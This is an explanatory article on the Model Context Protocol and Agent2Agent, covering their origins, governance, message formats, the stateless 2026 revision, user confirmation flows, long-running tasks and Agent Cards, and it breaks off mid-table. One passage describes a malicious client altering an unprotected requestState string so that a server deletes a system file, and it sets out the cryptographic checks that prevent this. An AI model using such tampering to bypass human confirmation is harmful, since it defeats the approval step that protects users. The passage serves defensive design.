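# Protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other, and how their interoperability is tested

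## What problem do agent protocols solve, and where did they come from?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a calendar. Different companies write the agents and the tools, usually without coordinating, so their programs need a protocol, which is an agreed set of message formats and rules that lets separately built programs communicate. The two main protocols for agents are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 so that one agent can find another and delegate work to it.

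### How a language model comes to act

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in code that reads the text and acts on it. The usual technique is function calling, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema (a formal list of the inputs and their types), as Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2025). When a function looks useful, the model writes a structured request with the function's name and inputs. The surrounding code, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model is given. The model then continues and may make another request.

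Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs a freight quote for moving 12 tons of castings from Rotterdam to Chicago. It requests one from a shipping firm's agent, which a different developer built. The shipping agent looks up the rate in the firm's database and sends back a price. The two agents communicate over A2A, and the shipping agent accesses the database through MCP.

Connecting an agent to a tool is different from connecting it to another agent. A rate database takes a route and a weight and returns a number. The shipping agent might ask whether the castings can get wet, take an hour to answer, or decline the job. Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that they wanted agents to work together "without limiting an agent to a 'tool'", and presented A2A as a complement to MCP.

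Both protocols reuse parts that web developers already know. JSON is a text notation for structured data in which each value has a label, as in `{"weight": 12}`. HTTP is the request-and-response protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, and much business software uses it too. JSON-RPC is a small convention for asking another program to run a function. The request contains the function's name (`method`), its inputs (`params`) and an `id`. The reply contains either a `result` or an `error`, and it repeats the `id` so that a program with several outstanding requests can match each reply to its request.

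### Counting connectors

Even with function calling, each framework had its own way of describing tools, so a tool that worked in one needed an adapter to work in another. When Anthropic launched MCP, it wrote that "every new data source requires its own custom implementation".

If 10 applications each need to reach 50 tools, and each pair needs its own connector, developers have to write 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. If they all adopt one protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, which makes 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. In general, M applications and N tools need M + N implementations instead of M × N connectors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of 100 agents and 500 tools, which would need 600 implementations instead of 50,000 connectors.

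These figures somewhat overstate the protocol's benefit, because they assume that every application wants every tool, which is rarely true, and that implementing a protocol takes about as much work as writing one connector. The saving also disappears when there is only one application, since connecting it to 50 tools takes 50 connectors without a standard and 51 implementations with one. The better argument for a protocol is that somebody who builds a fifty-first tool does the work once, and all 10 applications can use it.

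MCP began when David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, got tired of copying code back and forth between the Claude desktop application and his code editor, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* He recognised an M × N problem and took the idea of a protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers. They modelled it on the Language Server Protocol, which had already solved the same problem for editors. Under that protocol, a developer writes the error-checking for a programming language once, and any editor that follows the protocol can use it.

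Without a shared protocol, each pair of agents that communicate needs its own integration. Twenty agents that all need to reach one another would require 190 integrations, compared with 20 implementations of a shared protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes engineers in supply chains and finance who had to write new integration code for each pairing of frameworks, and start again with every new vendor. The foundation now hosts A2A and has an interest in presenting the problem this way, but the number of pairs doesn't depend on its account.

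The arithmetic does not account for misunderstandings between the connected programs, which can occur even when the connector works perfectly. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) points out that MCP does not prescribe what a tool's function means or how the application should plan its work.

### Three levels of interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to exchange messages, interpret them alike and complete work together. It helps to separate three levels of it:

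- Delivery: messages arrive, and the receiving program can parse them.
- Meaning: both sides interpret the messages alike.
- Reliance: each side has reason to rely on the other.

The purchasing agent sends `{"weight": 12, "unit": "ton"}` and the shipping agent parses it without trouble, so the message has been delivered. But an American developer may have meant the short ton of 2,000 pounds, while a Dutch shipping firm will probably assume a ton of 1,000 kilograms. The load could then be either about 10,900 kg or 12,000 kg, and no error message appears. The price that comes back is ambiguous in the same way if nobody has settled the currency or the fuel surcharge.

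Even if both agents mean the same thing by "ton", the purchasing agent still has to decide whether the other agent belongs to the shipping firm, whether it has authority to commit the firm to a price, and whether the price came from the rate database or was made up by the model. The shipping agent has its own checks to make, such as whether the caller may place orders. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) listed agent identity, delegated authority, security and reputation among the subjects for further standards to complement A2A. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, added cryptographic signatures to the Agent Card, the JSON document that lists an agent's skills, addresses and login requirements. A signature helps establish who published the card, but it is not evidence that the agent is honest or competent.

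Current protocols are strongest at delivering messages. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) rated 18 agent protocols on nine features. MCP got full marks for transport, streaming, message schemas and error handling, but none for clarifying a request, maintaining shared context or verifying that an action matches what the sender meant. A2A got full marks on everything except verification, which it partly supports. The ratings come mainly from specifications, not from running systems, and the paper calls them interpretive. It also says that, despite these marks, A2A does not settle whether two agents read a request the same way. A2A lets an agent ask for clarification, but an agent that doesn't realise it needs clarification won't ask for it.

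*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of handling an ambiguous request. A model could guess, it could decide for itself whether to ask a question, or it had to check each field of the request against a schema and ask about whatever remained open. One test used 57 flight bookings in which the customer's choice of airline was unresolved. Claude Sonnet got none right by guessing, 67% when free to ask, and 72% with the schema. On 1,172 ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the scores were 35%, 44% and 52%.

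The Cisco researchers offer this as support for a new protocol layer that would negotiate shared meaning before work begins. Their follow-up test, which kept the compulsory check but hid the list of possible answers from the model, complicates that case. Accuracy on a sample of the general-knowledge questions fell from 51% to 35%, barely better than guessing, while accuracy on the flight bookings stayed at 72%. A freight quote looks much more like a flight booking, because the fields are known in advance and the main task is to notice an empty one. For requests like that, the results support asking over guessing far more strongly than they support a new layer. The answers to the models' questions also came from a script that was always right, whereas a real purchasing agent might not know which ton it meant, and each condition ran only once.

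### Earlier agent languages

Researchers were working on the meaning level thirty years ago, long before language models. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) appeared in the early 1990s as a language and protocol by which software agents could exchange knowledge, as *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) recounts. Its designers borrowed from speech-act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats utterances as actions such as asking, asserting or ordering. Every KQML message opens with a performative, a word for the act the message performs. *The KQML Language* gives the example of a query about IBM's share price. In the same form, the freight request would look roughly like this:

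```
(ask-one
  :content  (RATE rotterdam chicago 12 ?price)
  :receiver shipping-agent
  :language LPROLOG
  :ontology FREIGHT-TERMS)
```

The last line names an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the terms of a domain and the relations between them. An ontology for trade might define *Product*, *Price* and *Customer* (*Fetch.ai*, 2025). `FREIGHT-TERMS` would define what `RATE` means and which ton the 12 refers to. This removes the ambiguity, provided both developers have already built the same ontology into their agents.

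The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards association that started in 1996, took the approach further. By January 2000 it had 56 members from 17 countries. Its Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL, had 22 performatives, according to *CBCL* (2026), and defined them in terms of the agents' mental states. To *inform* another agent of something, for example, the sender has to believe it and intend the receiver to believe it too. This definition is precise but very hard to check from outside, since the receiver can't see the sender's beliefs.

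Neither language caught on across the open web. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, attribute much of this to complexity and a poor fit with the web. Web servers mostly handle each request independently, while FIPA's agents held long, stateful conversations. They also cite experiments from the Agentcities project in which agents that met the standard still needed side agreements between their developers before they could work together. FIPA-ACL messages had a field for the ontology, but Fleming and colleagues note that it was only a label and gave agents with different vocabularies no way to reconcile them. Labrou, Finin and Peng, in a review of KQML and FIPA-ACL, complained that arguments over formal semantics had "monopolized the debate" at the expense of practical problems.

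The Semantic Web, which Tim Berners-Lee and two colleagues proposed in 2001, moved the formal vocabularies out of the messages and into web pages. But people had to label all that data, and few had a reason to do it.

Language models removed the need to agree on a vocabulary first. A developer can describe a tool as "returns the price in US dollars for sea freight between two ports, weight in metric tonnes, fuel surcharge not included", and a model that has never seen the tool can usually work out how to call it. Petrova and colleagues describe this as moving meaning from the data into the model. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) adds that agents built on these models can use ordinary language to negotiate meaning and clear up ambiguities as they go.

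Petrova and colleagues think the main obstacle was always that agents were not capable enough to make complicated standards worth adopting. That is plausible, but the newer protocols are also simpler and use HTTP and JSON. Because agents improved at the same time, it is hard to say how much each change helped.

The developers of a FIPA system could analyse a conversation formally before they ran it. With agents that rely on models, how a model interprets a tool description can change with the wording or the model, so developers can only learn whether two agents understand each other by running them. A conformance test checks that an implementation behaves as the specification requires, so it can show that the shipping agent received the number 12, but not which kind of ton the agent took it to mean.

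### Who runs MCP and A2A

Each of the two protocols started inside one company and then moved to a neutral host. Competitors are reluctant to build on a standard that a rival can change at will.

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies. On 23 June 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched A2A as a project of its own. Google gave the foundation the specification, the developer tooling and the SDKs, which are libraries that implement the protocol in particular programming languages.

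IBM had launched a competitor, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), in March 2025, a month before A2A, and had donated it to the Linux Foundation almost at once. On 29 August 2025, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) announced that IBM's protocol would merge into A2A and that its team would wind down separate development. Kate Blair of IBM joined A2A's technical steering committee, alongside representatives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP.

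MCP stayed with Anthropic for its first year. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation co-founded by Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. Anthropic donated MCP to it as one of three founding projects. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* states that MCP's governance model would stay the same, with the existing maintainers still making the decisions.

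On 17 August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation announced that it would also host A2A. The protocol already belonged to the Linux Foundation, so it was moving from the general portfolio there to the part that deals with agents, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. MCP and A2A now share a host but remain separate projects with their own specifications. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the "vertical" layer, which connects an agent to its tools and databases, and A2A as the "horizontal" layer, which connects an agent to its peers.

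## How does the Model Context Protocol connect an agent to tools?

MCP connects a host to one or more servers through clients. The host is the application that contains the model, such as the shipping firm's agent in the freight example. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications through MCP. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. If the shipping firm ran one server for its rate database and used a port operator's server for sailing schedules, its agent would contain two clients.

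The host keeps the full conversation. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* includes the design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. For example, if a firm's agent asks a port operator's server for sailings from Rotterdam, the server does not receive the customer's name or the price the firm is about to quote unless the model includes them in the request.

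A server can run on the same computer as the host, where the two exchange messages through a local channel named stdio, or on a remote machine that the client reaches over HTTP. It can offer three things:

- Tools are functions that the model can ask to have run, such as a rate lookup.
- Resources are pieces of data with an address, such as the firm's current table of fuel surcharges. The host can read them and add them to the text the model works from.
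- Prompts are message templates, usually for a person to pick from a menu. MCP Explained, a third-party guide, has one that takes a ticket number and returns "Summarize ticket T-1042 for a customer update."

### One rate lookup, step by step

The client starts with a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool. The definition of the rate lookup might look like this:

```json
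{
  "name": "get_freight_rate",
  "description": "Returns the freight price in US dollars between two
                  ports. Weight in metric tonnes. Excludes fuel surcharge.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin": { "type": "string" },
      "destination": { "type": "string" },
      "weight_tonnes": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "weight_tonnes"]
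  }
}
```

The schema here requires two strings and a number, which a program can check.

The host copies the definitions into the model's context, the text the model works from, which already contains the purchasing agent's request for a quote. The model then writes a function call, and the host hands it to the client, which sends this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: get_freight_rate
Mcp-Method: tools/call
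MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_freight_rate",
    "arguments": {
      "origin": "Rotterdam",
      "destination": "Chicago",
      "weight_tonnes": 12
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "shipping-agent", "version": "1.0" },
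      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| The three `MCP-` and `Mcp-` headers | Copies of the tool's name, the method and the protocol version, outside the JSON |
| `jsonrpc` | The version of JSON-RPC, always 2.0 |
| `id` | A number that the reply will repeat |
| `method` | The operation, here running a tool |
| `name` | Which tool to run |
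| `arguments` | The inputs, in the form that the tool's schema prescribes |
| `protocolVersion` | The version of MCP that this request follows |
| `clientInfo` | The client's name and version (recommended, not compulsory) |
| `clientCapabilities` | Optional features the client supports, here none |

The server checks the inputs, queries the database and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
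  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "{\"price_usd\": 4180}" }],
    "structuredContent": { "price_usd": 4180 },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The price appears twice because `content` holds text, which any client can pass to the model, while `structuredContent` holds data that a program can check. If the tool's definition includes an output schema, the server must return data that fits it. The host then adds the result to the model's context so the model can write its quote.

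Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. If the model had misspelled Rotterdam, the server would return a normal result with `isError` set to `true` and a message such as "Unknown port: Roterdam". The client should show this to the model, which can correct the spelling and try again. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a JSON-RPC error instead. Models are less likely to recover from these errors, so the client can choose whether to show them to the model.

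The MCP specification gives "must", "should" and "may" fixed meanings, as most internet standards do. A program has to follow every "must" to comply, but it can ignore a "should" if it has a good reason. Much of what would make an agent safe or pleasant to use is only a "should" in MCP.

### Why the 2026 version dropped sessions

The maintainers name each version of MCP after the date of its last incompatible change. The request above follows version 2026-07-28, the fifth, which replaced 2025-11-25. Under the older version, the client could not have sent this request straight away.

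The client first had to send an `initialize` request with its protocol version and capabilities, wait for the server to reply with its own, and confirm. A remote server could also issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) traces this design to MCP's original setting, in which a single application, such as Claude's desktop program, connected to a server process on the same computer. The two stayed connected, so it made sense for each to store information about the other.

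A busy remote server usually runs as several identical copies, and a load balancer sends each request to whichever copy is free. Suppose the shipping firm runs three copies of its rate server. The client initializes with copy A, which stores the session. The load balancer sends the next request to copy B, which rejects the request because it has no record of the session. To prevent this, the firm had to pin each client to one copy or have all three share a session store. Google's engineers needed MCP to handle millions of concurrent queries. They objected to this pinning in *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* and co-founded the working group that took on the problem.

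Version 2026-07-28 removes both the handshake and the session. Each request now includes, in its `_meta` field, the information the server used to receive during the handshake, so any copy of the server can answer any request. Under the protocol's statelessness rules, a server must not rely on earlier requests for context, even when they arrived over the same connection.

A client can call `server/discover` before using a server to get a list of the protocol versions and capabilities it supports. The reply sometimes includes instructions for the model. Every server must offer this call, but clients may skip it. The reply can also contain the server's name, but this name is unverified, and Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) advises clients against relying on it for security decisions.

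If a request uses a version that the server doesn't support, the server returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client tries again with one of those. This works among programs that follow the new design, but it can fail completely between the new design and the old one. The compatibility table in Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) shows that a client that supports only the new design can't use a server that supports only the old one, and that the reverse combination fails too. An old server may reject the new kind of request, never answer it, or process it under the old rules, which is the worst outcome because nobody sees an error.

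The client and server can still work together if one of them supports both the old and new versions. Over HTTP, a client that supports both sends a new-style request first. If the server rejects it without one of the new error codes, the client treats the server as old and sends `initialize`. The shipping firm can therefore upgrade its rate server without breaking its agent, as long as the server keeps answering `initialize` until the agent is upgraded too.

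### Routing, caching and state

The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers are for the machines between client and server. A gateway can use them to allow rate lookups and block bookings without parsing the JSON. A tool's designer can also mark an input, such as a region, to be copied into a header, so that a request about European freight goes to a European data centre. Passwords and personal data don't belong there, since every machine on the route can read headers.

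Tool lists now come with an expiry time and a scope. With a `ttlMs` of 300,000, a client can reuse the list for five minutes. A shipping agent that used to fetch the list for each of its 200 quotes an hour would need to fetch it only 12 times an hour. The scope is `public` if a shared cache may store the list, or `private` if it may not, for example because the server shows some tools only to callers with certain permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also recommends that servers return tools in the same order each time. Model providers can reuse their processing of the opening text that successive requests share, so a shuffled list costs money even if no tool has changed.

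Many tasks still need memory between calls. A freight booking, for example, might take one call to open the booking, a second to add the cargo and a third to confirm. Without a session, the server stores the booking under an identifier such as `bkg_8f3a` and returns that identifier as an explicit handle. The model then includes the handle as an ordinary input in the next two calls. The maintainers reported in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement that this works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle and use it with other tools.

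It also means the model can pass the wrong handle. Ordinary client code copied the session ID reliably, but now a model with two open bookings could add the castings to the wrong one. The server would accept the call, because both handles are valid and belong to the same caller. An expired handle is less of a problem, because the server can return an error and the model can open a new booking. The server should also check on every call that the caller has a right to the booking, since knowing its identifier doesn't prove that.

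InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) makes the general point that the new design moves work, including retries, to other layers. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to send the request again under a new `id`. Repeating a rate lookup is harmless. But MCP's core has no way to recognise a repeated request, so if the server completed a booking just before the connection broke, the second request would book the castings again unless the server's developer has built in a check for repeats.

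Still, developers seem to find the new version much easier to build on. Willison (2026), an independent developer, described in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* how he built three pieces of software for it within days of its release. He had lost interest in MCP because an agent with a command line and internet access could do most of the same things more flexibly. He came back to it partly because that kind of access is risky and needs a strong model, whereas MCP tools are easier to audit and simple enough for small models that run on a laptop.

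### Asking the user before acting

Some tools should not run without a person's approval. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* gives releasing software to production and issuing a refund as examples. In MCP, an elicitation is a server's request for information from the user. Under the old design, the server sent the elicitation to the client as a separate request while the original call stayed open, which again tied the client to one copy of the server.

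A multi round-trip request avoids this. The server ends the call early with a list of what it needs, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. Suppose the model calls a tool named `book_freight`, and the firm wants an employee to approve each booking. The server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
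      "confirm": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Book 12 tonnes, Rotterdam to Chicago, for $4,180?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["confirmed"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "kQ8fZx..."
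  }
}
```

The host turns the schema into a form with a box to tick and shows it to the employee, who might take ten seconds or go to lunch first. No connection stays open in the meantime. When the employee agrees, the client sends the original call again with a new `id` and two additions (the example leaves out `_meta`):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
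    "name": "book_freight",
    "arguments": { "quote_id": "q_5512" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm": { "action": "accept", "content": { "confirmed": true } }
    },
    "requestState": "kQ8fZx..."
  }
}
```

The server uses the `requestState` string to store information it will need later. The string might record that the employee saw a price of $4,180, so that the server books at that price even if the rate has since changed. The client must return the string unchanged and may not interpret it. Any copy of the server can then complete the booking from the second request alone.

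However, the note passes through the client, and a malicious client could alter it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a server that deletes files. Its note records that the process is at step 1, waiting for confirmation to delete files a, b and c. The client changes the step to 2 and replaces the listed files with a system file. If the server accepts the note without checking it, it treats the deletion as confirmed and deletes the system file.

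Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to treat the string as potentially hostile and to protect it cryptographically wherever tampering could do real damage. The server can, for example, attach a code computed from the string and a secret key. A client without the key can't produce a matching code for an altered string. The server should also include the user's identity, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the string, so that nobody can reuse an approval for a different booking. A client could still submit the same approval twice, so a server that must act only once has to keep its own record.

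A confirmation does not prove that a person ticked the box, because the client may collect the answer "from the user or other sources" and the server receives `"confirmed": true` in either case. If the host is an unattended agent whose developer lets the model fill in forms, the confirmation step only adds a second call to the model.

A server may send an elicitation only to a client that lists `elicitation` among its capabilities. The client in the rate lookup listed none, so `book_freight` would have to refuse the client's request. Körbächer recommends refusing cleanly in such cases rather than hanging or using an unsafe fallback. He also warns that the protocol doesn't stop a server from returning `input_required` forever, so developers need to set their own limit. Converting an existing tool also takes some work, because code that used to pause and wait for an answer has to exit and restart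 from the top.

### Jobs that take minutes or hours

An ordinary tool call keeps the client waiting until the result arrives, and a long wait can exceed the connection's time limit. Suppose the database has no rate for castings of an unusual size, so the tool forwards the request to the firm's pricing desk, which takes an hour to reply. The Tasks extension, an optional addition to MCP's core, handles jobs like this. It represents each job as an MCP task, which is separate from the A2A task that one agent delegates to another.

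The client lists the extension among its capabilities, and the server decides call by call whether to use it. If it does, it returns a task ID at once in place of the result. The client then sends `tasks/get` with that ID from time to time, and the reply contains one of five statuses:

- `working`: the job is still running.
- `input_required`: the server needs an answer, for example whether the castings can travel on an open deck. The client supplies it with `tasks/update`.
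- `completed`: the reply includes the result.
- `failed`: a JSON-RPC error stopped the job.
- `cancelled`: the server stopped the job at the client's request.

The server suggests how often the client should check the status. An hour's wait takes 720 requests if the client checks every 5 seconds, or 60 if it checks every minute. Some servers can also notify the client when the status changes. The ID stays valid after the connection closes, so an agent that saved it can resume checking after a crash and restart.

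Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a job counts as `completed` even if its tool reports an error, because `failed` is only for faults in the protocol exchange. A developer who takes `completed` to mean success could end up quoting a price that doesn't exist. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel but doesn't have to stop working, so the job may still end up `completed`.

Version 2025-11-25 included an experimental form of tasks in the core protocol. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) lists three problems with it. Client and server had to compare capabilities at several levels, a question to the user still blocked the connection, and the method for listing tasks could reveal one caller's tasks to another. The new version has a single capability flag and no method for listing tasks. A caller may need only an ID to retrieve a task,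 so servers must make IDs impossible to guess.

Tasks also bring back a little of the state that the new core removed. The client has to put the task ID in the `Mcp-Name` header so that a load balancer can send each status check to the copy of the server that holds the job. The shipping firm can send rate lookups to any of its three copies, but for the pricing desk it needs either this routing or a store that all the copies share.

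### Deprecated features and later revisions

The maintainers deprecated three older features in July 2026. All three still work, but new programs should not adopt them.

| Feature | What it did | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roots | Informed the server which folders the client wanted it to work in | Pass folders as tool inputs or set them in the server's configuration |
| Sampling | Let the server request text from the client's model | Call a model provider directly |
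| Logging | Sent the server's log messages to the client | Standard logging tools such as OpenTelemetry |

Jaiswal explains that Roots assumed a local file system, which a remote server often doesn't share with the client, and that Logging duplicated better tools. Some developers will miss Sampling, which let a server use the client's model, for example to summarise a document, so the server's developer needed no contract with a model provider. But it also let a server send any text to the client's model, and Jaiswal says Sampling was dropped because it blurred trust boundaries.

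A deprecated feature normally stays in the specification for at least twelve months, so the earliest removal date for these features is 28 July 2027. The maintainers can shorten the period to ninety days in exceptional cases, according to the Model Context Protocol page on versions.

In late November 2026, the July version of the Model Context Protocol was still the latest. The draft of the next version contained two small changes, an updated reference for client registration and a restored `_meta` field that the July version had accidentally dropped. On 11 November, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* that the protocol would have two releases a year from then on.

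### What MCP leaves undefined

The protocol specifies where a tool's description goes in a message, but does not ensure that the description is true. If a tool is described as returning prices without the fuel surcharge, but the database's prices include it, every message in the lookup is still valid. An output schema can require `price_usd` to be a number, but a wrong price would also pass that check. Tools can also have annotations, which are extra labels about their behaviour. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Deliberately misleading descriptions are a separate security problem.

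MCP also does not help to choose a tool. Anthropic's directory listed over 950 servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and two of them may well offer a tool named `search`. The specification suggests adding a prefix to tell such tools apart. MCP leaves it to the host's developer and the model to choose which tool suits a freight quote and how many tool definitions to give the model.

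Whether a call is wise is the hardest thing to standardise. An agent sends the same message to book the castings whether or not the customer has accepted the quote. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it leaves the design of the interface open. A shipping agent that answers quotes at three in the morning probably has nobody watching it, so its developer has to decide in advance which calls it may make alone. For instance, the developer could allow every rate lookup but hold every booking until the office opens.

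## How does Agent2Agent let one agent hand work to another?

In A2A, the agent that asks for work is the client agent and the agent that does the work is the remote agent. In the freight example, the manufacturer's purchasing agent is the client agent and the shipping firm's agent is the remote agent. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects:

- An Agent Card describes the remote agent and how to reach it.
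- A message is one communication between the two agents, such as a request or a question.
- An A2A task is a unit of delegated work with its own identifier and status.
- An artifact is a result of that work, such as the quote.

### Reading the Agent Card

The purchasing agent first needs the shipping agent's Agent Card. The usual place for it is a fixed path on the firm's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A client agent can also look in a catalogue of agents, or its developer can enter the details by hand. A manufacturer that already ships with the firm knows the domain, so the fixed path is enough. A shortened card might look like this:

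```json
{
  "name": "Freight Agent",
  "description": "Quotes sea freight between Europe and North America.",
  "version": "1.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://shipping.example/a2a/grpc",
      "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" },
    { "url": "https://shipping.example/a2a/json",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
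  "securitySchemes": {
    "key": { "apiKeySecurityScheme":
             { "location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key" } }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [{ "schemes": { "key": { "list": [] } } }],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "quote-freight",
    "name": "Freight quote",
    "description": "Returns a price for a shipment between two ports.",
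    "tags": ["freight", "quote"],
    "examples": ["Quote 5 tonnes of machine parts, Hamburg to Montreal"]
  }]
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Required? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `name`, `description`, `version` | What the agent is, and which release of it is running | Yes |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Addresses in order of preference, each with its message format and A2A version | Yes |
| `capabilities` | Optional features that the agent supports | Yes |
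| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Formats that the agent accepts and returns | Yes |
| `skills` | The kinds of work that the agent offers | Yes |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | Ways to log in, and which of them a caller must use | No |
| `provider` | The organisation behind the agent | No |
| `signatures` | Cryptographic signatures of the card | No |
| `documentationUrl`, `iconUrl` | Links to further documentation and an icon | No |

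The purchasing agent reads the skills and finds one that fits. Unlike an MCP tool's definition, an A2A skill has no schema for its inputs. It can list the formats it accepts, such as plain text, but has no field for the facts it needs. This card therefore doesn't show that a quote requires a weight.

Next the purchasing agent picks an address from `supportedInterfaces` and must take the first entry it can use. If it doesn't support gRPC, it skips the gRPC entry and takes the second.

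The card also gives the login method, here an API key that the manufacturer's agent sends in a header with every request. The manufacturer gets the key outside A2A, for example when it opens an account with the shipping firm. A2A also supports standard HTTP logins, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS, which web developers already use.

Some remote agents have an extended card that only logged-in callers can fetch. The shipping firm could use one to show a skill for contract rates to existing customers but not to competitors.

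### From request to quote

The purchasing agent now sends its first message:

```
POST /a2a/json/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: shipping.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
X-API-Key: ...

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "Please quote sea freight for 8 crates of iron
               castings, Rotterdam to Chicago."
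    }]
  }
}
```

`ROLE_USER` marks a message from the client agent, even if no person is involved. Each part of a message contains text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. The message has no field for the requested skill, so the shipping agent has to work out from the text that the client agent wants a freight quote.

The shipping agent could answer with a single message and no A2A task, which would suit a simple question such as whether the firm serves Chicago. For the quote it creates an A2A task. The request gives the number of crates but not their weight, so the shipping agent sets the status to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and attaches a question: what does each crate weigh, in kilograms? The purchasing agent replies "1,500 kg" in a second message, which includes the A2A task's ID. Eight crates make 12,000 kg, so the shipping agent calls the rate lookup through MCP with a weight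 of 12 metric tonnes. It then returns the finished A2A task:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-71",
    "contextId": "ctx-19",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "quote-1",
      "name": "freight-quote",
      "parts": [{
        "data": {
          "price_usd": 4180,
          "weight_kg": 12000,
          "fuel_surcharge_included": false
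        },
        "mediaType": "application/json"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The question about kilograms also settled which ton the two agents meant.

The shipping agent returns the quote as an artifact because messages are less dependable. The remote agent doesn't have to store every message, and a client agent that loses its connection may miss some. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* therefore forbids clients to rely on messages for critical information. If the shipping agent mentioned the fuel surcharge only in a progress message, the purchasing agent might never receive it.

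The shipping firm chooses the labels inside the artifact, such as `price_usd`. A client agent can ask for JSON, and in one of the specification's examples it also attaches a schema for the answer. But A2A does not require the remote agent to follow that schema, so the purchasing agent may have to work out what the labels mean.

### The states of an A2A task

An A2A task usually moves through its states like this:

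```
SUBMITTED --> WORKING --> COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED or REJECTED
               |   ^                     (ended)
               v   |
    INPUT_REQUIRED or AUTH_REQUIRED
              (paused)
```

| State | Effect | Freight example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `SUBMITTED` | Not yet started | The shipping agent has acknowledged the request |
| `WORKING` | In progress | It is looking up the rate |
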